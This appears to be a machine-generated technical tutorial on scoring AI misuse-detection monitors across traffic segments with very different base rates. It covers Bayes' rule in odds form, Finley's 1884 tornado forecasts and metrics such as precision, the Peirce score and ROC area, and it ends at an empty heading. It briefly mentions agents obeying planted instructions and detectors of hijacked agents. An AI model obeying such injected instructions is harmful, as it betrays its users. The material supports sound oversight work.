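# Evaluating classifier alerts across deployment segments with very different base rates

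## Alerts, base rates and deployment segments

Companies that offer large language models to the public also run classifiers, automated systems that scan the traffic and raise alerts for apparent misuse or unsafe outputs. The events behind these alerts, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an AI agent obeying a planted instruction, are rare in most traffic but much more common in some parts of it. This makes alerts hard to interpret, because the same classifier can raise mostly false alerts among ordinary chat users and mostly true ones among accounts already under suspicion. Medicine, weather forecasting and computer security faced this problem before AI developers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

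### What a monitor does

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor as "a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful". It may read single prompts, single answers, or the whole record of a run by an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as e-mail. The monitor typically scores how suspicious the material is and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

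The response to an alert varies a good deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists the company's options when activity looks unsafe: block the output, route the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it mostly chose rerouting. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told about the switch. On its later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic outright blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, part of its documentation for developers, describes a heavier consequence. Once suspicious activity exceeds defined thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for one end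 user if the customer supplies an identifier for each of them, and otherwise for the customer's entire organisation. A false alert can therefore mean that one person gets a slightly weaker answer or that a whole company loses access.

An alert rate also needs a unit, such as requests or sessions. Anthropic runs the Fable classifiers on every user request, but at launch it reported that the safeguards trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. Per-request and per-session rates can differ greatly. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, independently each time, a harmless session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of producing at least one alert. The unit can also change over time. In *Cyber Safety*, written for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI planned to move from checks on accounts to checks on requests in most cases.

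A segment is a part of the monitored traffic that somebody reports separately, such as a product, customer group, language or topic. Developers already treat some segments differently. For example, OpenAI applies different cyber safeguards to its API customers than to users of Codex, its coding product. The base rate is the share of items in a segment that are actually the event the monitor is meant to detect, and it can differ between segments by a factor of hundreds.

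Test sets rarely resemble any deployment segment. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

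### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes

A yes-or-no monitor can do four things with an item.

| | The event is real | The item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor flags it** | hit | false alarm |
| **The monitor passes it** | miss | correct pass |

All the usual rates are ratios of these four counts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates the counts with an invented year of daily rain forecasts: 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct passes (which the group calls "correct negatives").

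| Rate | How to compute it | Rain example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | (hits + misses) ÷ all items | 105 ÷ 365 = 29% |
| Hit rate (recall, sensitivity, true-positive rate) | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 82 ÷ 105 = 78% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes) | 38 ÷ 260 = 15% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 82 ÷ 120 = 68% |
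| Flag rate | (hits + false alarms) ÷ all items | 120 ÷ 365 = 33% |
| Likelihood ratio | hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate | 0.78 ÷ 0.146 = 5.3 |

The false-alarm *rate* is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here 15%. People often confuse it with the false-alarm *ratio*, a term meteorologists use for the share of alerts that are false, here 32%. When events are rare, the two can differ a hundredfold.

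The hit rate is calculated only from the left-hand column of the two-by-two table, and the false-alarm rate only from the right-hand column. Adding more harmless items of the same kind changes neither rate. Precision uses both columns, so it changes whenever their relative size does. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about medical models that doctors test on separate patient groups. The false-positive rate depends only on how the model scores healthy patients, while precision depends on the scores of both classes and the prevalence within the group.

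Evaluators have to define the event before they can calculate a base rate or precision, and the definition affects both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, and the scope deliberately includes dual-use work such as virology. A vaccine researcher's question that is sent to the weaker model therefore counts as a true positive, even though she intended no harm. If the event were malicious intent, her question would be a false positive, and both the base rate and the precision would be lower even though the classifier's alerts were the same.

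Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% is a flag rate. A flag rate sets an upper limit on false alarms, but it isn't enough to determine how many alerts are false. Where events are very rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the flag rate almost equals the false-alarm rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' theorem links base rate and precision, and it is simplest when written in odds, the ratio of events to non-events. A base rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

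The derivation needs only the four counts. The number of hits equals the number of real events times the hit rate. The number of false alarms equals the number of harmless items times the false-alarm rate. Divide one by the other:

hits ÷ false alarms = (events ÷ harmless items) × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

On the left stand the odds that a flagged item is a real event. The first bracket on the right holds the odds before anyone has seen an alert, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Hence:

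**odds after an alert = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

In the rain example, the odds of rain before a forecast are 105 to 260, or about 0.40. Multiplying them by 5.3 gives about 2.2, which matches the 82 to 38 in the table.

When the monitor does not flag an item, the same rule multiplies the odds by (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate), which is below 1 whenever the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate.

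Papers on detectors usually give the equivalent formula for precision itself. With base rate π it reads, in the version that Abbasi and colleagues use:

precision = π × hit rate ÷ (π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

The odds form separates the segment's contribution (the odds before an alert) from the monitor's (the likelihood ratio). It also makes published figures quick to check. Abbasi and colleagues report that one of their trained detectors, at an attack rate of 2%, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The odds of an attack were 1 to 49 before an alert and 1 to 12.2 after it, so an alert multiplied the odds by about 4.

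### One monitor in three segments

Suppose a hypothetical monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90. It covers three segments: consumer chat (A), coding agents (B), and accounts already under investigation (C). Each item is a conversation in A, an agent run in B, and an account in C. We assume the monitor has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in all three segments.

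| | A: consumer chat | B: coding agents | C: accounts under investigation | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,102,000 |
| Real events | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.03% |
| Hits | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| Misses | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 999 | 19 | 11,017 |
| Correct passes | 989,901 | 98,901 | 1,881 | 1,090,683 |
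| Odds before an alert | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 19 | 1 to 3,672 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Odds after an alert | 1 to 111 | 1 to 11 | 4.7 to 1 | 1 to 41 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.3% | 82.6% | 2.4% |

Precision differs between A and C by a factor of more than 90, and all of that difference comes from the base rate.

The overall precision of 2.4% in the last column does not match the precision of any of the three segments. It is close to A's figure because A supplies 89% of the alerts. If chat traffic doubled at the same base rate, overall precision would fall to about 1.7%, even though precision within each segment would stay the same.

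A difference in base rates can outweigh a good alert. An account in C that the monitor has not yet checked has a 5% chance of being a real event, more than five times the chance for a conversation in A that the monitor has flagged.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this point for computer security, using a hypothetical installation with a few tens of workstations. The installation produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore about 20 in a million records.

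Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The hit rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, at the stricter false-alarm rate, reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise attacks does, and that one should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to find. Several of the detectors whose published results he compared had false-alarm rates roughly 10 to 1,000 times higher than he required.

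The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the inputs are less certain. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and for human tolerance of false alarms he relied on studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Twenty-two years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the fallacy was still in effect and that the field still lacked a clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate entails.

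### Three questions about an alert

Alarms can be extremely informative even when only 2% of them are real, as in Axelsson's example. A detector that catches everything and wrongly flags 1 benign item in 1,000 has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so an alarm multiplies the odds that an item is a real intrusion by 1,000. A security officer may still be right to ignore these alarms, because 98% of them are false.

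Whether an alert carries information, whether it is worth acting on, and whether two segments can be compared are three separate questions.

An alert carries information if it changes the odds of a real event, that is, if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. The monitor flags 10,089 conversations in A, and 90 of them are real events. A random selection of the same size would contain about one. The monitor's precision is therefore only 0.9%, but that is 89 times the base rate. Flagging accounts at random in C would reach a precision of 5%, far higher than the monitor's in A, even though those flags would carry no information.

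Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "more likely". According to the abstract of *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, even with a good detection system, a signal may not make the user more likely to be a hacker than a normal user. That is true, but the signal may still have made the user far more likely to be a hacker than before.

Whether to act on an alert depends on precision, the response it triggers, and the harm done by misses and false alerts. In segment A, only one in 112 alerts is a real event. That may be acceptable if an alert only moves a conversation to a slightly weaker model, but hardly if it suspends the account. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research similarly distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, while deliberately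 over-forecasting fog at an airport can be justified because the consequences of missing fog are so serious.

Recent AI work does not always distinguish between how informative an alert is and how useful it is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour, calls a monitor "informative" if it misses at most 25% of the unethical cases and reaches a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%. The invented monitor above passes with a precision of 89%. At segment A's base rate, it would fail with a precision of 0.9%, though each alert would still multiply the odds by the same factor. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1% would fail even at a base rate of 8%, with a precision of 61%, although its alerts multiply the odds by 18. The criterion is a sensible minimum for usefulness at one particular base rate, but "informative" is the wrong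 name for it.

Comparing segments is harder. Precision is unsuitable because it mostly reflects the base rates. Skill scores, which rescale a result so that a monitor with no skill gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, help only if they don't change with the base rate. The likelihood ratio meets this condition as long as the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. The example sets these rates equal across segments, but in real traffic one segment's harmless items may look much more suspicious than another's. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of hard negatives (harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks), the same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

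Accounts already under investigation presumably include many such cases. If the monitor's false-alarm rate in C were 5% instead of 1%, its likelihood ratio there would drop from 90 to 18, making it clearly worse in C than in A. Yet its precision in C would be 49%, still more than fifty times its precision in A.

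## Theory: how each score responds when only the base rate changes

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Usually twice a day from March to May, he had marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the dispute that followed. The dispute produced several of the scores still used for yes-or-no forecasts, mostly under later names.

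| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's warnings did carry information. Tornadoes followed 28% of them, against a base rate of 1.8%, and a warning multiplied the odds of a tornado by 21. Accuracy hides this because the 2,680 correct passes dominate the score. It can even rise when a forecaster discards information. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates what would have happened if Finley had withdrawn about half his tornado warnings at random. He would have caught 14 tornadoes instead of 28, yet his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%.

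### The scores proposed in reply

Gilbert first suggested ignoring correct forecasts of no tornado and dividing the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred. That gives 28 ÷ 123, or 0.228. Meteorologists now call this ratio the threat score. Gilbert saw that it depends on how common the event is, so he also subtracted the hits expected from random forecasting. Finley issued 100 warnings, and 51 of the 2,803 occasions brought a tornado, so random warnings would be expected to produce 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Subtracting these from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.216, now called the equitable threat score.

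In November 1884, the logician C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a fraction *i* of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser flags a share *r* of all items, regardless of what they are, the hit rate is *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* and the false-alarm rate is (1 − *i*)*r*. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is therefore *i*, which is the Peirce score. For Finley, it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

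M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, presented a fourth proposal that December. He multiplied precision by the hit rate, again with a correction for chance, and got 0.142. His score is the square of what machine-learning researchers call the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0.38 for Finley.

Gilbert thought his chance-corrected ratio could also compare success in predicting tornadoes with success in predicting other events. Comparing a monitor across two segments is the same problem, and the ratio is unsuitable for it because it changes with the base rate. If tornadoes were ten times as common and Finley's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, Gilbert's ratio would double to 0.43, although Finley would be no better at telling tornado weather from other weather. The Peirce score would stay at 0.523.

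### A test for base-rate independence

The same experiment works for any score. Write π for the base rate, H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and q for the flag rate. As shares of all items, the four cells of the table are:

- hits: πH
- misses: π(1 − H)
- false alarms: (1 − π)F
- correct passes: (1 − π)(1 − F)

The flag rate is then q = πH + (1 − π)F. If π cancels when we substitute these expressions into a score's formula and simplify, the score does not depend on the base rate.

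Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes an equivalent test with counts. Multiply one column of the table by any positive number, which makes that class more common but keeps its mix of right and wrong answers. The score must not change. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give the general rule for scores at a fixed threshold: they are independent of the base rate exactly when they are functions of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alone. (The paper uses specificity, which is 1 − F.)

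The table below applies the test to the monitor from the three-segment example, with H = 0.9 and F = 0.01 everywhere.

| Score | Formula | A: 0.01% | B: 0.1% | C: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | πH + (1 − π)(1 − F) | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Precision | πH ÷ q | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.826 |
| F1 | 2πH ÷ (π + q) | 0.018 | 0.151 | 0.861 |
| Threat score | πH ÷ (π + q − πH) | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.756 |
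| Equitable threat score | (πH − πq) ÷ (π + q − πH − πq) | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.745 |
| Heidke score | 2(πH − πq) ÷ (π + q − 2πq) | 0.017 | 0.150 | 0.854 |
| Matthews correlation | (H − F) × √[π(1 − π) ÷ q(1 − q)] | 0.089 | 0.271 | 0.854 |
| Brier skill score, calibrated | square of the Matthews correlation | 0.008 | 0.073 | 0.730 |
| Average precision | H × precision + (1 − H) × π | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.748 |
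| **Peirce score** | H − F | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| **Likelihood ratio of an alert** | H ÷ F | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Likelihood ratio of a pass** | (1 − H) ÷ (1 − F) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| **Odds ratio** | H(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − H) | 891 | 891 | 891 |
| **ROC area** | (1 + H − F) ÷ 2 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| **Symmetric extremal dependence index** | see below | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.967 |

The formulas for the Brier skill score, average precision and ROC area cover the special case of a monitor that only flags or passes. All three metrics are usually used for monitors that output a graded score.

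### Scores that move with the base rate

Accuracy ranges from H, when everything is an event, to 1 − F, when nothing is. It barely changes in the example only because H and 1 − F happen to be close. The accuracy of a monitor that never raises an alert changes much more, from 99.99% in A to 99.9% in B and 95% in C. The example monitor is less accurate than that baseline in two of the three segments.

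F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, so when the hit rate is constant, F1 changes only with precision. When events are rare, precision is roughly the base rate times the likelihood ratio, and F1 shrinks in proportion to the base rate. A difference in base rates alone can produce an F1 of 0.018 in one product and 0.861 in another, though a reader who saw those scores would probably conclude that the monitor was broken in the first.

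The Heidke score, which statisticians call Cohen's kappa, corrects accuracy for chance. It is the improvement over the accuracy expected of random flags, divided by the largest possible improvement. Finley's score is 0.36. The correction fixes the problem Gilbert raised, because a forecaster who never predicts a tornado now gets 0. But the score still rises from 0.017 in segment A to 0.854 in segment C when only the base rate changes.

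The Matthews correlation changes less, but still by a factor of almost ten between A and C. For very rare events, it falls in proportion to the square root of the base rate, so a tenfold drop in prevalence cuts it to about a third. This matters because researchers often choose it specifically for imbalanced data. Opitz collected the reasons papers give for their choice of score, and one paper recommends the Matthews correlation as a "balanced measurement when the classes are of very different sizes".

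Macro F1, another popular choice in Opitz's collection, is the plain average of the F1 for events and the F1 for harmless items. It weights both classes equally but still changes with the base rate, because the F1 of each class depends on how common the other class is. In the example, macro F1 is 0.51 in A, 0.57 in B and 0.93 in C. The average of the two classes' *recall*, (H + 1 − F) ÷ 2, is 0.945 in every segment. Opitz shows that this average equals the accuracy one would get if both classes were equally common.

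**Probability forecasts.** Some monitors output a probability instead of a yes or no. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill. The Brier skill score tries to correct this by comparing the monitor with a forecaster who always quotes the base rate:

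Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score ÷ [π(1 − π)]

The example monitor's Brier skill score is −99 in A, −9.1 in B and 0.69 in C if we treat each alert as a 100% probability of a real event and each pass as 0%. The score in A is so low because alerts there are far from certain. A fairer version replaces each alert with the precision in its segment and each pass with the share of passed items that are real events. The monitor is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and its Brier skill score equals the square of the Matthews correlation, which is Doolittle's score from 1884. Calibration removes the negative values, but the score still ranges from 0.008 to 0.730 because it depends on the base rate.

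Prati and Johari show that this dependence comes from the weights in the Brier score, which is π times the mean squared error on events plus (1 − π) times the mean squared error on harmless items. The two errors themselves don't depend on the base rate.

**Ranked lists.** Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each real event in a list of all items ranked by suspicion. A random ranking scores the base rate, apart from small-sample effects. As the base rate falls, more harmless items appear between the real events and lower precision at every rank, even if the monitor separates the two groups as well as before.

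### Scores that do not move

The Peirce score and the two likelihood ratios contain only H and F, so π cannot affect them. In the example, a pass cuts the odds of an event to about a tenth.

The odds ratio is the first likelihood ratio divided by the second, or, in counts, hits times correct passes divided by misses times false alarms. Stephenson notes that its logarithm is approximately normally distributed when every cell holds more than about five items, which makes its significance easy to test. Finley's log odds ratio is 3.81, with a standard error of 0.31. A forecaster without skill would have a log odds ratio of 0, so chance is not a plausible explanation for Finley's results.

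The odds ratio is easy to misread as the odds that an alert is real. Finley's value of 45 means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a warning as after an all-clear. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research centre, misreads it as odds of roughly 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so those odds were about 1 to 2.6. Misreading the example monitor's 891 in the same way would overstate the odds that an alert is real by a factor of about 99,000 in segment A.

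The ROC area covers all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting half. Lowering the base rate by adding more harmless items of the same kind leaves that probability unchanged. This holds only within one population, because an area computed over several pooled segments also depends on how the segments' scores and base rates differ.

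The symmetric extremal dependence index comes from meteorology, where Ferro and Stephenson proposed it in 2011 for rare events such as severe storms. With natural logarithms its formula is:

[ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] ÷ [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

It is 0 when H = F and approaches 1 for a perfect monitor. Because it uses logarithms, it responds clearly to changes in small false-alarm rates. Cutting F from 1% to 0.1%, for example, barely changes H − F but matters greatly to anyone reading the alerts. An older, related score, the extreme dependency score, uses only the base rate and the share of items that are hits. It varies with the base rate (0.98, 0.97 and 0.93 in the three segments), and because false alarms do not enter the formula, a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect 1.

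The results above are purely arithmetic. The Joint Working Group calls the hit rate "very sensitive" to how frequent the event is, although the formula doesn't include the base rate. The remark makes sense only if forecasters in practice catch a different share of rare events than of common ones. Whether AI monitors also do this between segments is an empirical question.

### Equitability

Many of the scores that change with the base rate are *equitable*, a term that sounds like fairness. In 1992 the meteorologists Gandin and Murphy defined a score as equitable if it gives the same expected value to every forecaster without skill, whether they guess at random, always predict the event or never predict it. Accuracy fails this condition badly, as it did in Finley's case. The Peirce and Heidke scores satisfy it, giving all such forecasters an expected value of 0.

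Despite its name, the equitable threat score is only approximately equitable, as Hogan and colleagues pointed out in 2010. If one of four items is an event and somebody flags one item at random, the guess is right with probability ¼ and scores 1. Otherwise it scores −1/7. The average is therefore ¼ − 3/28 = 1/7, not 0. The Peirce and Heidke scores both average exactly 0 in this example, because a wrong guess scores −1/3 on each. The discrepancy soon becomes negligible as samples grow. For 1,000 items with ten events and ten random flags, the expected equitable threat score is below 0.001.

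A bigger problem for comparing segments is that equitability fixes only the score for guessing. It doesn't restrict how a useful monitor's score changes with the base rate, and Gilbert's score rises from 0.009 in segment A to 0.745 in segment C. The Joint Working Group writes that the score's equitability "allows scores to be compared more fairly across different regimes", such as wet and dry climates, but this is true only of the zero that guessing receives.

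Conversely, the hit rate is independent of the base rate but not equitable, because a monitor that flags everything gets 1 and one that flags nothing gets 0. Opitz treats prevalence invariance and chance correction as separate properties. By his definitions, macro recall has both, while macro precision (the average of the precision for events and the precision for harmless items) has only chance correction.

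### Rescaling to a no-skill level

A natural response to varying base rates is to subtract what a monitor without skill would have achieved. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general formula:

skill score = (score − reference score) ÷ (perfect score − reference score)

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) use this approach for security operations centres, where analysts face far more alerts than they can investigate. The items their software ranks by estimated risk are alerts from other programs, and the events are the alerts that a real attack caused. Events make up between 1% and 98% of the alerts in each of their eight datasets.

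The composite skill score in that study averages six rescaled measures: the ROC area, average precision, a balanced Brier score that gives equal weight to the errors on true and false alerts, and three variants of these that give each type of alert equal weight. The no-skill level is 0.5 for the ROC area and the base rate for average precision. For the balanced Brier score, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, it is 0.75, which a program reaches by giving every alert a risk of 0.5.

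Applied to the invented monitor, with one type of alert per segment so that the variants coincide, the composite behaves as follows.

| | A: 0.01% | B: 0.1% | C: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area, rescaled | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Balanced Brier score, rescaled | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Average precision | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.748 |
| Average precision, rescaled | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.735 |
| **Composite skill score** | **0.56** | **0.58** | **0.80** |

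Rescaling average precision hardly changes it in segment A, where the no-skill level is 0.0001 and there is almost nothing to subtract. At a base rate of 98%, the highest in the study, the same monitor would have a rescaled average precision of 0.89. This dependence on the base rate carries over to the composite, which rises from 0.56 to 0.80 even though the monitor's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

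The rescaled ROC area and balanced Brier score stay constant because they were already independent of the base rate before rescaling. For accuracy, precision and average precision, the formula sets no skill to 0 and perfection to 1, but where a real monitor falls between them still depends on the base rate. The Heidke score, for example, is accuracy rescaled to a no-skill level, and it changes more with the base rate than accuracy does.

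Dividing precision by its no-skill level removes more of the base rate's effect than subtracting that level does, but only odds remove it entirely. Precision divided by the base rate, which marketers call lift, is 89 in A, 83 in B and 17 in C. Lift cannot exceed 20 in C, because the base rate there is 5% and precision cannot exceed 100%. Odds have no upper limit, and the odds that an alert is correct divided by the base-rate odds give the likelihood ratio, which is 90 in all three segments.

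None of this undermines the study's main findings, because Uetz and colleagues rely chiefly on the ROC area and offer the composite as a quick impression of overall performance. The composite is also reasonable for comparing two ranking methods on the same dataset, since the base rate is the same for both, but differences between datasets are harder to interpret.

Wheatcroft also objects to skill scores in general, partly because they are biased in small samples. If two forecasting systems are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the expected skill score of one relative to the other, based on mean squared error, is 1 − N ÷ (N − 2) for N forecasts. With 12 forecasts that is −0.2, although the true difference is zero. He prefers to report the difference between the two systems' scores. Small-sample problems matter in segments with only a handful of known events, and the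 Joint Working Group also cautions that the Brier skill score needs larger samples for rarer events.

### Mutual information and intrusion-detection capability

Information theory seems to offer a more direct answer to whether an alert carries information. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

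A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The question "is this conversation a real event?" has only 0.0015 bits in segment A, because the answer is almost always no. Mutual information is the average amount by which the monitor's verdict reduces this uncertainty. The simplest formula starts from the verdict instead of the event, and gives the same number:

mutual information = h(q) − πh(H) − (1 − π)h(F)

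It is zero exactly when H = F, so it tests whether the monitor's verdict carries any information. Its size depends heavily on the base rate, because a monitor can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with.

In 2006, Gu and colleagues proposed intrusion-detection capability, a computer security metric that divides the mutual information by h(π), the uncertainty before detection. The result is the share of uncertainty that the detector removes, from 0 to 1.

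| | A: 0.01% | B: 0.1% | C: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the verdict, bits per item | 0.0015 | 0.0114 | 0.286 |
| Mutual information, bits per item | 0.00055 | 0.0055 | 0.205 |
| Intrusion-detection capability | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Capability varies much less than F1 does, but it still nearly doubles between A and C. Dividing by h(π) doesn't cancel the base rate because, as events become rarer, the mutual information falls in proportion to π, whereas h(π) falls more slowly, roughly as π log₂(1/π). The ratio therefore approaches zero, but only logarithmically.

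Within a single segment, a score's dependence on the base rate is useful, because someone choosing a threshold for consumer chat wants a measure that reflects how rare events are there. The dependence is a nuisance only when one compares scores between segments.

### What the independent scores miss

A score that doesn't depend on the base rate can't reflect how many false alerts people will have to deal with, because that number depends on how many harmless items there are. Suppose the developer in segment A can choose between the original monitor, a looser one, and a very cautious one that flags only the most blatant cases.

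| Segment A | Original | Looser | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 95% | 1% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 0.001% |
| Hits | 90 | 95 | 1 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 49,995 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| Peirce score | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Odds ratio | 891 | 361 | 1,010 |
| Symmetric extremal dependence index | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.43 |

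The Peirce score is highest for the looser monitor, which finds five more events but raises about 40,000 more false alarms. The Joint Working Group and CAWCR both observe that the score is weighted towards the hit rate when events are rare, and the Joint Working Group suggests that it may be more useful for more frequent events. Segment A has 100 events and 999,900 harmless items, so each additional hit adds 1/100 to the score and each additional false alarm subtracts 1/999,900. One hit therefore offsets 9,999 false alarms in A, compared with 999 in B and 19 in C. These ratios are the odds against an event in each segment, and there is no reason why they should match the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

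Likelihood and odds ratios fail in the opposite direction, because both are highest for the cautious monitor, which finds one event out of a hundred. Another weakness of the odds ratio is that very different monitors can have the same value. A monitor that catches half of all events and flags 0.11% of harmless items also has an odds ratio of 891, but its alerts multiply the odds of an event by 446 instead of 90.

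The cautious monitor scores well below the other two on the extremal dependence index, but those two score nearly the same even though one raises five times as many false alarms as the other. The index is the most robust of the four scores here as a single-number summary for comparing segments, but it is not enough for a developer to decide which monitor to deploy.

Like the Peirce score, the ROC area does not change when only the base rate changes, so it can be high even when most alerts are false. In the dataset with the lowest base rate, Uetz and colleagues had 44 true alerts among 9,186. Their combined ranking method reached an ROC area of 0.99 and put 43 of the 44 in the top tenth of the list, compared with an average of 28.6 when they sorted by the severity level of the detection rule. That is a strong result for an analyst who can read only a tenth of the alerts, but fewer than one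 in twenty alerts in that top tenth were true.

No single number can avoid such trade-offs. Stephenson points out that, for a given number of items, a complete description of a two-by-two table takes three numbers. The base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate are enough, and every threshold score in this section follows from them. A report that gives all three for each segment lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

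### Which score answers which question

| Question | Suitable score | Comparable between segments with different base rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Does an alert carry any information? | Likelihood ratio different from 1, or log odds ratio different from 0 | Yes |
| How strongly does an alert change the odds of an event? | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Yes |
| How reassuring is it when the monitor stays silent? | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Yes |
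| Does the monitor separate events from harmless items better in one segment than in another, at its current threshold? | Hit rate and false-alarm rate side by side; extremal dependence index if one number is essential | Yes |
| Does it separate them better across all thresholds? | ROC area, computed within each segment | Yes |
| How many of the alerts in this segment are real? | Precision | No: it describes one segment at one base rate |
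| Which of two monitors ranks this segment's items better for reviewers who read only the top of the list? | Average precision | No |
| Which of two monitors has the better balance of precision and hit rate on the same data? | F1 | No |
| Do the monitor's probabilities improve on always quoting the base rate? | Brier skill score | No |
| How much of the uncertainty in this segment does the monitor remove? | Mutual information, or intrusion-detection capability for the share | No |

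## Simulation and reanalysis: how pooling creates skill that no segment has

A score can be independent of the base rate within every segment and still mislead when items from several segments are pooled in one table. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed this with weather forecasts. Hamill had earlier published an ROC curve for wind forecasts five days ahead that looked far better than experience suggested it should. The paper's explanation is that many common scores indicate skill merely because the places in the sample have different climates.

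### Two islands with unpredictable weather

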